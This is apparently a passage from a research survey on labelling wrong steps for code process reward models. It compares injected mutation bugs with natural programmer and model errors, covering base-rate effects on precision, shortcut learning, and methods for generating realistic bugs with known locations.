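Researchers trained a classifier on Python functions to detect misused variables, where the programmer wrote one variable's name instead of another's. Half of the training functions were correct and half contained a randomly injected misuse. The classifier was almost perfect on new functions made the same way. When the researchers replaced the injected bugs in the test set with real ones from GitHub, precision (the share of flagged functions that are actually buggy) fell by 7% and recall (the share of buggy functions that the classifier flags) fell by 56%.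 They then added a large amount of correct code, as in a real project, and precision fell to 3%.

The fall in recall is the better evidence about injected errors. As in the multiplication experiment, the injected errors covered the real ones well, because random replacement could have produced any variable misuse bug. But programmers are more likely to mix up `start` and `end` than `start` and `filename`, and a classifier trained mostly on odd mix-ups gets few examples of plausible ones.

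The researchers then trained a model in two phases, starting with about 150,000 injected bugs and an equal number of correct functions. The second phase used a few hundred real bugs among tens of thousands of correct functions. To separate the effects, they also ran a version whose second phase had the same proportions but injected bugs. On real bugs in unseen projects, the results in per cent were:

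| Training | Misused variable: precision | Recall | Wrong operator: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs, half the functions correct | 3.4 | 35.4 | 9.7 | 49.1 |
| Same, then injected bugs among mostly correct code | 35.6 | 6.3 | 26.9 | 5.9 |
| Same first phase, then real bugs among mostly correct code | 64.8 | 13.7 | 52.3 | 44.0 |
| Only real bugs among mostly correct code | 0 | 0 | 47.7 | 25.9 |

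Realistic proportions made the classifier much more cautious about flagging bugs, but it then missed about 94% of them. Replacing the second phase's injected bugs with real ones improved both precision and recall. For wrong operators, recall rose from 5.9% to 44.0%. Even operator swaps, the simplest mutations in Ma and colleagues' recipe, therefore differ from the operator mistakes that programmers make.

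Injected bugs were still useful. Without them, the misused-variable classifier labeled every function correct. Training on all the data in one phase also did badly, probably because the real bugs were so heavily outnumbered. *Can we learn from developer mistakes?* (2022) reports similar results for a model that locates and repairs bugs. Training on mutants alone beat training on real fixes alone, though real fixes gave far fewer false alarms. Training on mutants first and real fixes afterwards worked best.

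Training on injected errors isn't always the main reason a classifier does poorly on real ones. *RXSynth* (Eslamloo and Roy, 2026) used a language model to write 4,275 pairs of faulty and repaired Java methods modelled on real examples. Seven kinds of classifier were trained on these pairs and tested on 170 real pairs, seeing one method at a time. The chance that a faulty method scored as more suspicious than a repaired one was only 0.55 to 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing. A classifier trained on real bugs reached only 0.64.

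The researchers suggest that a method alone often doesn't contain enough information. For example, whether it needs to check for a missing value depends on what other code passes to it. A PRM has a similar problem when it scores `n = 1` without access to the rest of the function, and training on more realistic wrong steps wouldn't solve it.

Eslamloo and Roy also found that similarity between training and test bugs can inflate test scores. When they trained a classifier on synthetic bugs modelled on the same real bugs they used for testing, its score rose from 0.57 to 0.83, even though the synthetic methods weren't copies of the real ones. A PRM's score could be inflated in a similar way if different mutants of one reference solution appear in both its training and test sets.

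### Why does the share of wrong steps matter?

Most mutation datasets contain roughly as many wrong steps as right ones, but most lines that a good code model writes are right. Let $b$ be the share of steps that are wrong, $r$ the share of wrong steps that a model flags, and $f$ the share of right steps that it flags by mistake. The precision of its flags is

$$\frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

For He and colleagues' first misused-variable classifier, $r$ is 35.4%, and the published figures imply that $f$ is about 5.4%. Its precision would be 87% if half the functions had bugs, but it is 3.4% on the test set, which has 183 correct functions for each buggy one.

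In their preprint, Ye and colleagues report 65% accuracy on wrong steps and 84% on right ones, which gives $r = 0.65$ and $f = 0.16$. About 44% of the steps in their training data are wrong, and at that rate 76% of the PRM's flags would be correct. If only one line in 20 were wrong, 18% would be correct. The 18% figure assumes that the PRM recognizes natural errors as well as injected ones, so the true figure is probably lower.

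Requiring a more extreme score before flagging a step reduces false alarms, but it doesn't change how the model ranks steps. He et al. varied the amount of correct code in the second phase while keeping the same buggy functions. They measured average precision, which summarizes precision over all possible thresholds. Moving from equal numbers of correct and buggy functions to their natural proportions raised it from 7.4% to 21.0% for misused variables and from 19.8% to 39.9% for wrong operators. The extra correct code therefore improved the ranking, perhaps because it included more code that looks odd but works.

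Too many right steps can cause the opposite problem. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that PRMs often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps, partly because right steps dominate their training data. Researchers using mutation labels can choose the ratio of right to wrong steps freely, since they get right steps from reference code and wrong ones from mutation. The best ratio depends on whether false alarms or missed errors do more harm in a given use.

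### Does the model learn about bugs or about edits?

A model can also do well on injected errors by learning to detect edited code or unlikely steps instead of working out whether each step is right. A PRM usually starts as a language model, so it can already estimate how likely a piece of code is.

Suppose that at the comparison in the counting function, a code model gives the correct operator, `<=`, a probability of 60% and `<` a probability of 38%. The other four comparisons, `>`, `>=`, `==` and `!=`, share the remaining 2%. A mutation rule that picks one of the five wrong operators at random will pick one of those four 80% of the time. When the model makes a mistake, it writes `<` 95% of the time (38 of 40). A PRM that flags any operator the code model gives a probability below 5% would therefore catch 80% of the mutants but only 5% of the model's mistakes.

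A model's mistakes are sampled from its own predictions, so they tend to be steps it considers likely. The shortcut of flagging unlikely steps therefore fails on natural errors, but it works on mutants because they aren't sampled this way. This difference could help explain why Mahmud's reviewers missed more model-written circuit bugs than mutants, though that experiment didn't test for it.

Eslamloo and Roy's second experiment provides direct evidence of a different shortcut. The classifiers received the faulty and repaired versions of a method together and had to pick the faulty one. CodeBERT and CodeT5, trained on synthetic pairs, were right on 70% and 75% of the real pairs. But a rule that always picks the shorter version was right on 85%, because repairs usually add code, such as a missing check.

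On the 36 pairs where the repair didn't make the method longer, CodeBERT's accuracy was 54% and CodeT5's was 50%, about the same as guessing. GPT-5.5, which wasn't trained on this dataset, got 94% of these pairs right, so they were solvable. The two trained models had apparently learned mostly to rely on length. This still helped on real bugs because real repairs also add code, so good results on natural errors don't prove that a model has learned what makes code wrong.

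Length is a less useful clue when a mutation swaps one operator, because both versions have about the same number of tokens. But the edit itself is still a clue in Ma and colleagues' data, where no altered line has a positive label.

Ye and colleagues' refactored steps make this clue less reliable, because a correct edit gets a positive label. But a teacher model asked to preserve a line's behaviour will usually write something natural, while a deliberate mistake may look strange, so likelihood could still separate correct edits from deliberate mistakes.

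Another possible shortcut is to recognize difficult problems. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, compared several ways to predict whether a model-written program is correct without running it, including classifiers that use a language model's internal activations. Predictors built on one benchmark also worked on another, but largely because they recognized problems the model tends to fail. They were much worse at ranking different programs for the same problem, which best-of-N requires.

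Problem difficulty is a poor predictor of mutation labels, because each reference solution supplies both right and wrong steps for the same problem, often after the same prefix. This is an advantage over rollout labels, which difficulty predicts better because rollouts from nearly every prefix fail on very hard problems.

To test whether a code PRM relies on shortcuts, researchers could easily compare it with a baseline that scores each step by its probability under the original language model. Another easy test is to remove the problem description and score the steps again. Only the description makes `x <= k` right and `x < k` wrong, so a PRM that does equally well without it must be using something else.

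### What has been tested on reward models themselves?

*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* comes closest to a direct test, although it concerns logic problems. The researchers injected an error into a chain of logical steps and recalculated the later steps so that they followed from it. Training a PRM on these examples improved its choice among eight candidate solutions on logical reasoning benchmarks. If a language model wrote those candidates in the usual way, at least some benefit carried over to errors that models make. The paper describes the transfer to mathematics as only "preliminary".

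This method also trains the PRM on steps that come after an error, which the main recipes for code don't do. But the result may not apply to code, because each step in a formal logic problem either follows from the earlier ones or doesn't, while a line such as `n = 1` can't be classified so definitely.

The only direct evidence for code is still the small, uncertain benefit of Ma and colleagues' filter. Other work, including Ye and colleagues' preprint, tests models on the same kind of error they trained on. *Honesty Is a Race* evaluates its bug finder on 337 mutants of unseen MBPP problems, each paired with the correct program. Such a test can show whether a model handles new problems, but not whether it recognizes natural mistakes.

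In coding agents, a step is an action such as opening a file or running a test. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) argues that many methods for scoring these steps measure how relevant a step looks, or rely on evidence from late in the run, without showing that the step affected the outcome. A PRM could therefore give low scores in failed runs without identifying the step that caused the failure.

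No study published by early October 2026 appears to have compared a code PRM's scores on injected and natural wrong steps. Researchers could do so by measuring how often the PRM flags new mutants and how often it flags the first wrong steps in the hand-marked sample of failed programs proposed in the previous section, with the threshold set to give the same rate of false alarms on correct model-written code. They would also need to test the same base model after training it on a small set of natural errors instead of mutants. Otherwise, a lower detection rate on natural errors could mean only that those errors are harder to find.

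## Can injected bugs be made more like model errors without losing the label?

Researchers can make injected bugs more realistic, but the most realistic ones don't come with a step label. If a method changes one line of a working program, the bug is as easy to locate as any other mutation. But bugs that a model makes by accident while writing a lot of new code could be anywhere in that code. The most promising options for a PRM are probably bugs confined to one function and labels made by repairing a model's own failed programs, though both make the labels somewhat less precise.

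### Operators that fit the project

Standard mutation operators do not change names, because there are too many possible replacements. Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2016), in *Tailored Mutants Fit Bugs Better*, limit the replacements to what the project already contains. Their operators replace a variable with another of a compatible type, a method with another that takes the same kinds of input, or a constant with one that the project uses in a similar context. A single replacement in the corrected program recreates a real Java fault in which the programmer called `getPct` instead of `getCumPct`.

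They tested the operators on about 250 faults from Defects4J. When they allowed mutants anywhere in the affected classes, adding the new operators raised the share of faults coupled to at least one mutant by 8 percentage points, to 80%. When they allowed mutants only in the lines the fix changed, the gain was 14 points. This gain is more relevant to step labels because the mutant and the real fault are in the same place. The operators still missed faults that involved reordered arguments, a moved statement or a condition that lacked a special case.

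The new operators also produce about four times as many mutants as the standard ones, so Allamanis and colleagues rank the replacements with a simple language model. They prefer the least likely ones, reasoning that surprising code is more often faulty. For a PRM, the opposite order would probably work better, because a code model tends to assign high probability to its own mistakes.

### Learning from past fixes

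Instead of designing operators by hand, researchers can learn them from bugs that programmers have already fixed. *Semantic bug seeding* (2021) presents SemSeed, which does this for JavaScript:

1. Collect fixes that changed a single line, and reverse them so that they turn correct code into faulty code.
2. Replace the specific names and constants with placeholders to get a general pattern.
3. Look for code that fits the pattern and has names with similar meanings.
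4. Apply the pattern there, with names and constants that suit the new location.

For example, one fix corrected a program's check of which operating system it was running on. SemSeed can use that fix to break a check of the processor type, but it does not change a check of an error code that has the same grammatical form. *The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches* reports that SemSeed's dataset contains 3,600 fixes from 100 projects. Training on the seeded bugs significantly improved a learned bug detector.

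The location of each bug is exact only because SemSeed learns from one-line fixes. Its bugs may be realistic one-line mistakes, but it can't reproduce a wrong algorithm or a misread requirement. Its bugs also resemble human programmers' mistakes. To imitate a code model's mistakes, researchers could apply the same procedure to that model's failed programs and their corrections.

A neural network can also learn to turn correct lines into faulty ones. *Improving Automated Program Repair with Domain Adaptation* (2022) used such a network to inject bugs into the project that a repair model would later work on, so that the model's training examples matched that project's code. This improved repair by about 4% to 23%, depending on the model and the amount of data. The equivalent for a PRM would be to inject bugs into correct programs written by the policy.

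### Does a stronger bug writer help?

Mohsin and colleagues varied the source of the mutants used to train their coding agent. One version trained only on mutants made by fixed rules, and the others also used mutants from a language model. The results in per cent were:

| Source of training mutants | Training problems with every mutant caught | Fresh mutants caught | Problems solved | Accepted patches that were correct |
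|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 100 | 66 | 40.4 | 35.0 |
| Untuned model of the agent's size | 99 | 71 | 41.1 | 37.5 |
| Model from the agent's own family | 95 | 78 | 41.9 | 39.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88 | 85 | 43.0 | 41.7 |

With rules alone, the agent's tests caught every mutant in training but only 66% of fresh ones. With the strongest bug writer, training was harder, and the tests caught 85% of fresh mutants. The difference is large, but it measures detection of mutants, not natural errors. The versions also may not have been tested on the same fresh mutants, since the check used 64 for the rules-only version and 32 for each of the others.

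The last column is better evidence about natural errors because it covers patches that the agent wrote itself. The patches it accepted were correct 41.7% of the time after training with the strongest bug writer, compared with 35.0% after training with rules alone. Part of that gain comes from the agent writing correct patches more often.

A stronger bug writer can be used without making the bug's location less certain. In one example, the system made eight mutants of a patch with eleven changed lines, and each mutant had its fault on one recorded line. The agent had written the code around the fault, which reduces the prefix mismatch. To get step labels this way, researchers would have to start from patches that pass the tests, because a mutant of a faulty patch can fail for reasons unrelated to the mutation.

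The bugs are still deliberate, however. Mahmud's reviewers missed more model errors than mutants, but making mutants harder to catch doesn't necessarily make them more realistic. BugFarm, the system from *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (2023), puts bugs where a particular detector is likely to miss them, and there is no reason to expect a code model to make its mistakes there.

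*SWE-Synth* (2025) tested realism more directly by asking 11 people with Python experience to tell bugs written by a language model from real ones on GitHub. They were right 55% of the time. The published counts imply 377 judgments, and with that many, 55% is barely distinguishable from guessing. But bugs that each look real can still be unrepresentative as a group. If a model wrote only believable off-by-one errors, people might take every one for real, although the set would contain no missing imports or misread requirements.

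### Bugs made by accident

Sonwane and colleagues produced the accidental bugs in *BugPilot* by having an agent add features to working projects. According to the paper's overview, if all the tests still passed, the agent had to keep changing the code until one failed. Some of the bugs may therefore be less accidental than described.

To find out whether these bugs make better training data, they first trained Qwen3-32B on about 5,600 successful repairs of older bugs, all by Claude Sonnet 4. They then added about 1,200 more repairs from one source at a time. The results are the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved, averaged over three runs:

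| Additional training bugs | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Deliberate bugs | 49.9% |
| SWE-Smith | 50.5% |
| Human edits | 50.7% |
| Accidental bugs | 51.9% |

The ranking supports the case for realism, but the differences are small. Accidental bugs beat SWE-Smith by 1.4 points, or about seven problems out of 500. In a smaller 14B model, adding them lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%, although using them for reinforcement learning raised it to 42.2%. The models were trained to repair bugs rather than to score steps.

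The bugs would be hard to use for step labels in any case, because the researchers know only that something in the change broke a test. The average feature added about 416 lines across four files, and the failing test could belong to a seemingly unrelated part of the project.

*SWE-Hub* (2026) limits accidental errors to one function. The system hides the body of a working function, shows a language model the rest of the file, and asks it to rewrite the function. The model may fail to handle an empty list or choose a poor algorithm on its own. Because the rest of the program is unchanged, the fault must be in the new function. This provides a step label for a PRM that scores whole functions, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues. The new function must fit the existing calls to it, but its internal variables can have any names, so harmless differences should break the program less often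 than when a single line changes.

MBPP solutions, however, are often a single function, in which case the label would contain no more information than a label on the whole program. Hiding individual functions is more useful for longer programs.

### Keeping only the realistic bugs

Researchers could also inject many bugs and discard the unrealistic ones. Alrashedy, Hellendoorn and Orso (2023), in *Learning Defect Prediction from Unrealistic Data*, use a neural network to represent each program as a vector, so that similar programs are close together. From a set $D_u$ of unrealistic examples and a smaller set $D_r$ of real ones, they keep

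$$\{\,u \in D_u : \min_{r \in D_r} \delta(u, r) < c\,\},$$

where $\delta$ is the distance between two vectors and $c$ is a cutoff. They train a classifier on the examples they kept and then on the real ones. For general bugs, they had about 306,000 synthetic examples and 4,500 real ones. In several of their experiments, which also covered security vulnerabilities, training on just the closest 10% beat every other setup. Eslamloo and Roy note that in one setting, training on the full synthetic set actually made results worse.

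This approach keeps the step label because selection doesn't alter the bug. For a PRM, the real examples could be the policy's failed programs. Nobody would have to find the first wrong step in them, because the method compares whole programs.

However, changing `<=` to `<` probably moves a program's vector very little, so the distance may depend mostly on the program's topic and style. The method would then select reference solutions that look like the policy's code, whether or not their bugs look like the policy's bugs. That would still reduce the prefix mismatch, but selection can't add kinds of error that the original recipe never produced.

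### Repairing a model's failed program

The reverse approach is to start with a failing program that the policy wrote, find the smallest change that makes it pass its tests, and label the changed line as the wrong step. The policy wrote both the mistake and the code before it, so neither is artificial.

Using the policy's own failed programs also avoids the main cause of incorrect negative labels in mutation data, which is a suffix that doesn't fit the changed line. In a failed program, the policy wrote the suffix to follow its own line. If it wrote `count = 0`, it probably used `count` later, so no repair would need to change that line.

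The problem is that several equally small repairs may exist. Consider the earlier function that misreads the task and compares a running total with `k`:

```python
def count_at_most(xs, k):
    total = 0
    n = 0
    for x in sorted(xs):
        total += x
        if total <= k: n += 1
    return n
```

Changing `total += x` to `total = x` makes the function correct. So does changing `total <= k` to `x <= k`. Both repairs replace one token, but on different lines, so the size of the repair doesn't determine which line was wrong.

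The two repairs do reveal something about the earlier lines. If a repair leaves every line before line $i$ unchanged, those lines are a recoverable prefix, because the repaired program completes them. If $i(R)$ is the first line that repair $R$ changes, the first wrong step under the recoverability standard therefore satisfies

$$\text{first wrong step} \;\ge\; \max_R\, i(R).$$

Repairing the comparison on line 6 shows that lines 1 to 5 are recoverable, including `total += x`, which the other repair would label wrong. This suggests choosing the latest of the smallest repairs, which here marks the line where the count first goes wrong. Without the restriction to small repairs, replacing the last line with `return sum(x <= k for x in xs)` would always be chosen, and the PRM would learn that mistakes occur in return statements.

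A repair therefore gives stronger evidence for the positive labels before it than for the negative label on the changed line, though even the positive labels are only as reliable as the tests.

Ban and colleagues come close to this approach with their repaired SQL queries, but they don't look for the smallest repair. Eslamloo and Roy tie each label in their Java dataset to the code that the repair changes. They check that the repair removes that fault, even if the Java method could still fail elsewhere. Running the code confirmed this for 84.2% of a sample of 500 pairs. Each label covers one fault, but training a PRM also requires knowing whether the other lines are correct.

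Another limitation is that some failed programs have no small repair. If the policy chose the wrong algorithm, the repair may replace thirty lines, and the label is then no more precise than one on the whole program. Discarding these programs would leave mainly local mistakes, which mutations already imitate best. The remaining data would be natural but still unrepresentative of the policy's errors.

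### Combining mutations with rollouts

A few rollouts could catch many mutation labels that are wrongly negative. When a changed line fails with the original suffix, the policy can write several new completions after that line, and researchers can discard the negative label if any of them passes. Suppose half of all completions after `count = 0` pass. Three independent attempts would expose the false label 87.5% of the time, since $1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875$. This takes far fewer completions than a binary search that uses up to 20 at every cut. A subtle bug such as `x < k` would usually keep its negative label, because few completions would compensate for it.

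The policy can also generate the wrong steps. Researchers could take one of its programs that passes the tests and have the policy regenerate each line several times, given only the preceding lines. They would insert each new line before the original suffix, run the tests, and use rollouts to check the lines that fail. Because they would not instruct the policy to make mistakes, its errors should occur where its predictions are uncertain, unlike the randomly placed errors in the arithmetic experiments of Wu and colleagues. Neither Ye and colleagues nor Dai and colleagues tried this combination, so its benefit is a prediction.

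This approach wouldn't cover problems that the policy never solves, so for those researchers could start from reference solutions or label some failures by hand. They needn't label many. In the second phase of training their bug detectors, He and colleagues used only 626 real misused variables and 872 real operator mistakes.

### Is there a trade-off between realism and location?

These methods suggest a trade-off, although this is an inference from comparing them and not a result that any of the studies reports:

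| Source of the bug | How natural the error is | What is known about its location |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed operator rule | artificial | one token |
| Operator learned from past fixes | imitates a real one-line bug | one line |
| Strong model told to insert a bug | varied but deliberate | one line, if the edit is that small |
| Model rewriting a hidden function | accidental | one function |
| Agent adding a feature | accidental | the whole change |
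| Smallest repair of a failed program | the policy's own | often one line, but repairs can disagree |

In the first five rows, the location becomes less precise as the error becomes more natural. The likely reason is that errors are more natural when a model writes more of the code itself, but the tests can only show that the fault is somewhere in that code. The label therefore applies to everything the model wrote, whether that is one function or 400 lines.

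The trade-off between realism and reliable labels isn't strict. Selecting realistic mutants can improve a dataset without changing any labels, and a policy that rewrites one line can make a natural mistake in a known place. The running-total error also looks more like a mutation after the repair. It is far from the reference solution, but only one token away from the odd but correct program that uses `total = x`. An error can therefore seem impossible to produce by mutation only because the recipe started from a different correct program.

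Realism and exact line labels are hardest to combine for mistakes that develop over several lines, such as a wrong algorithm. People could reasonably disagree about which line is the first mistake even after reading the whole program, so more realistic injection won't settle it. For these errors, a label on a block or function is less precise but more likely to be correct.
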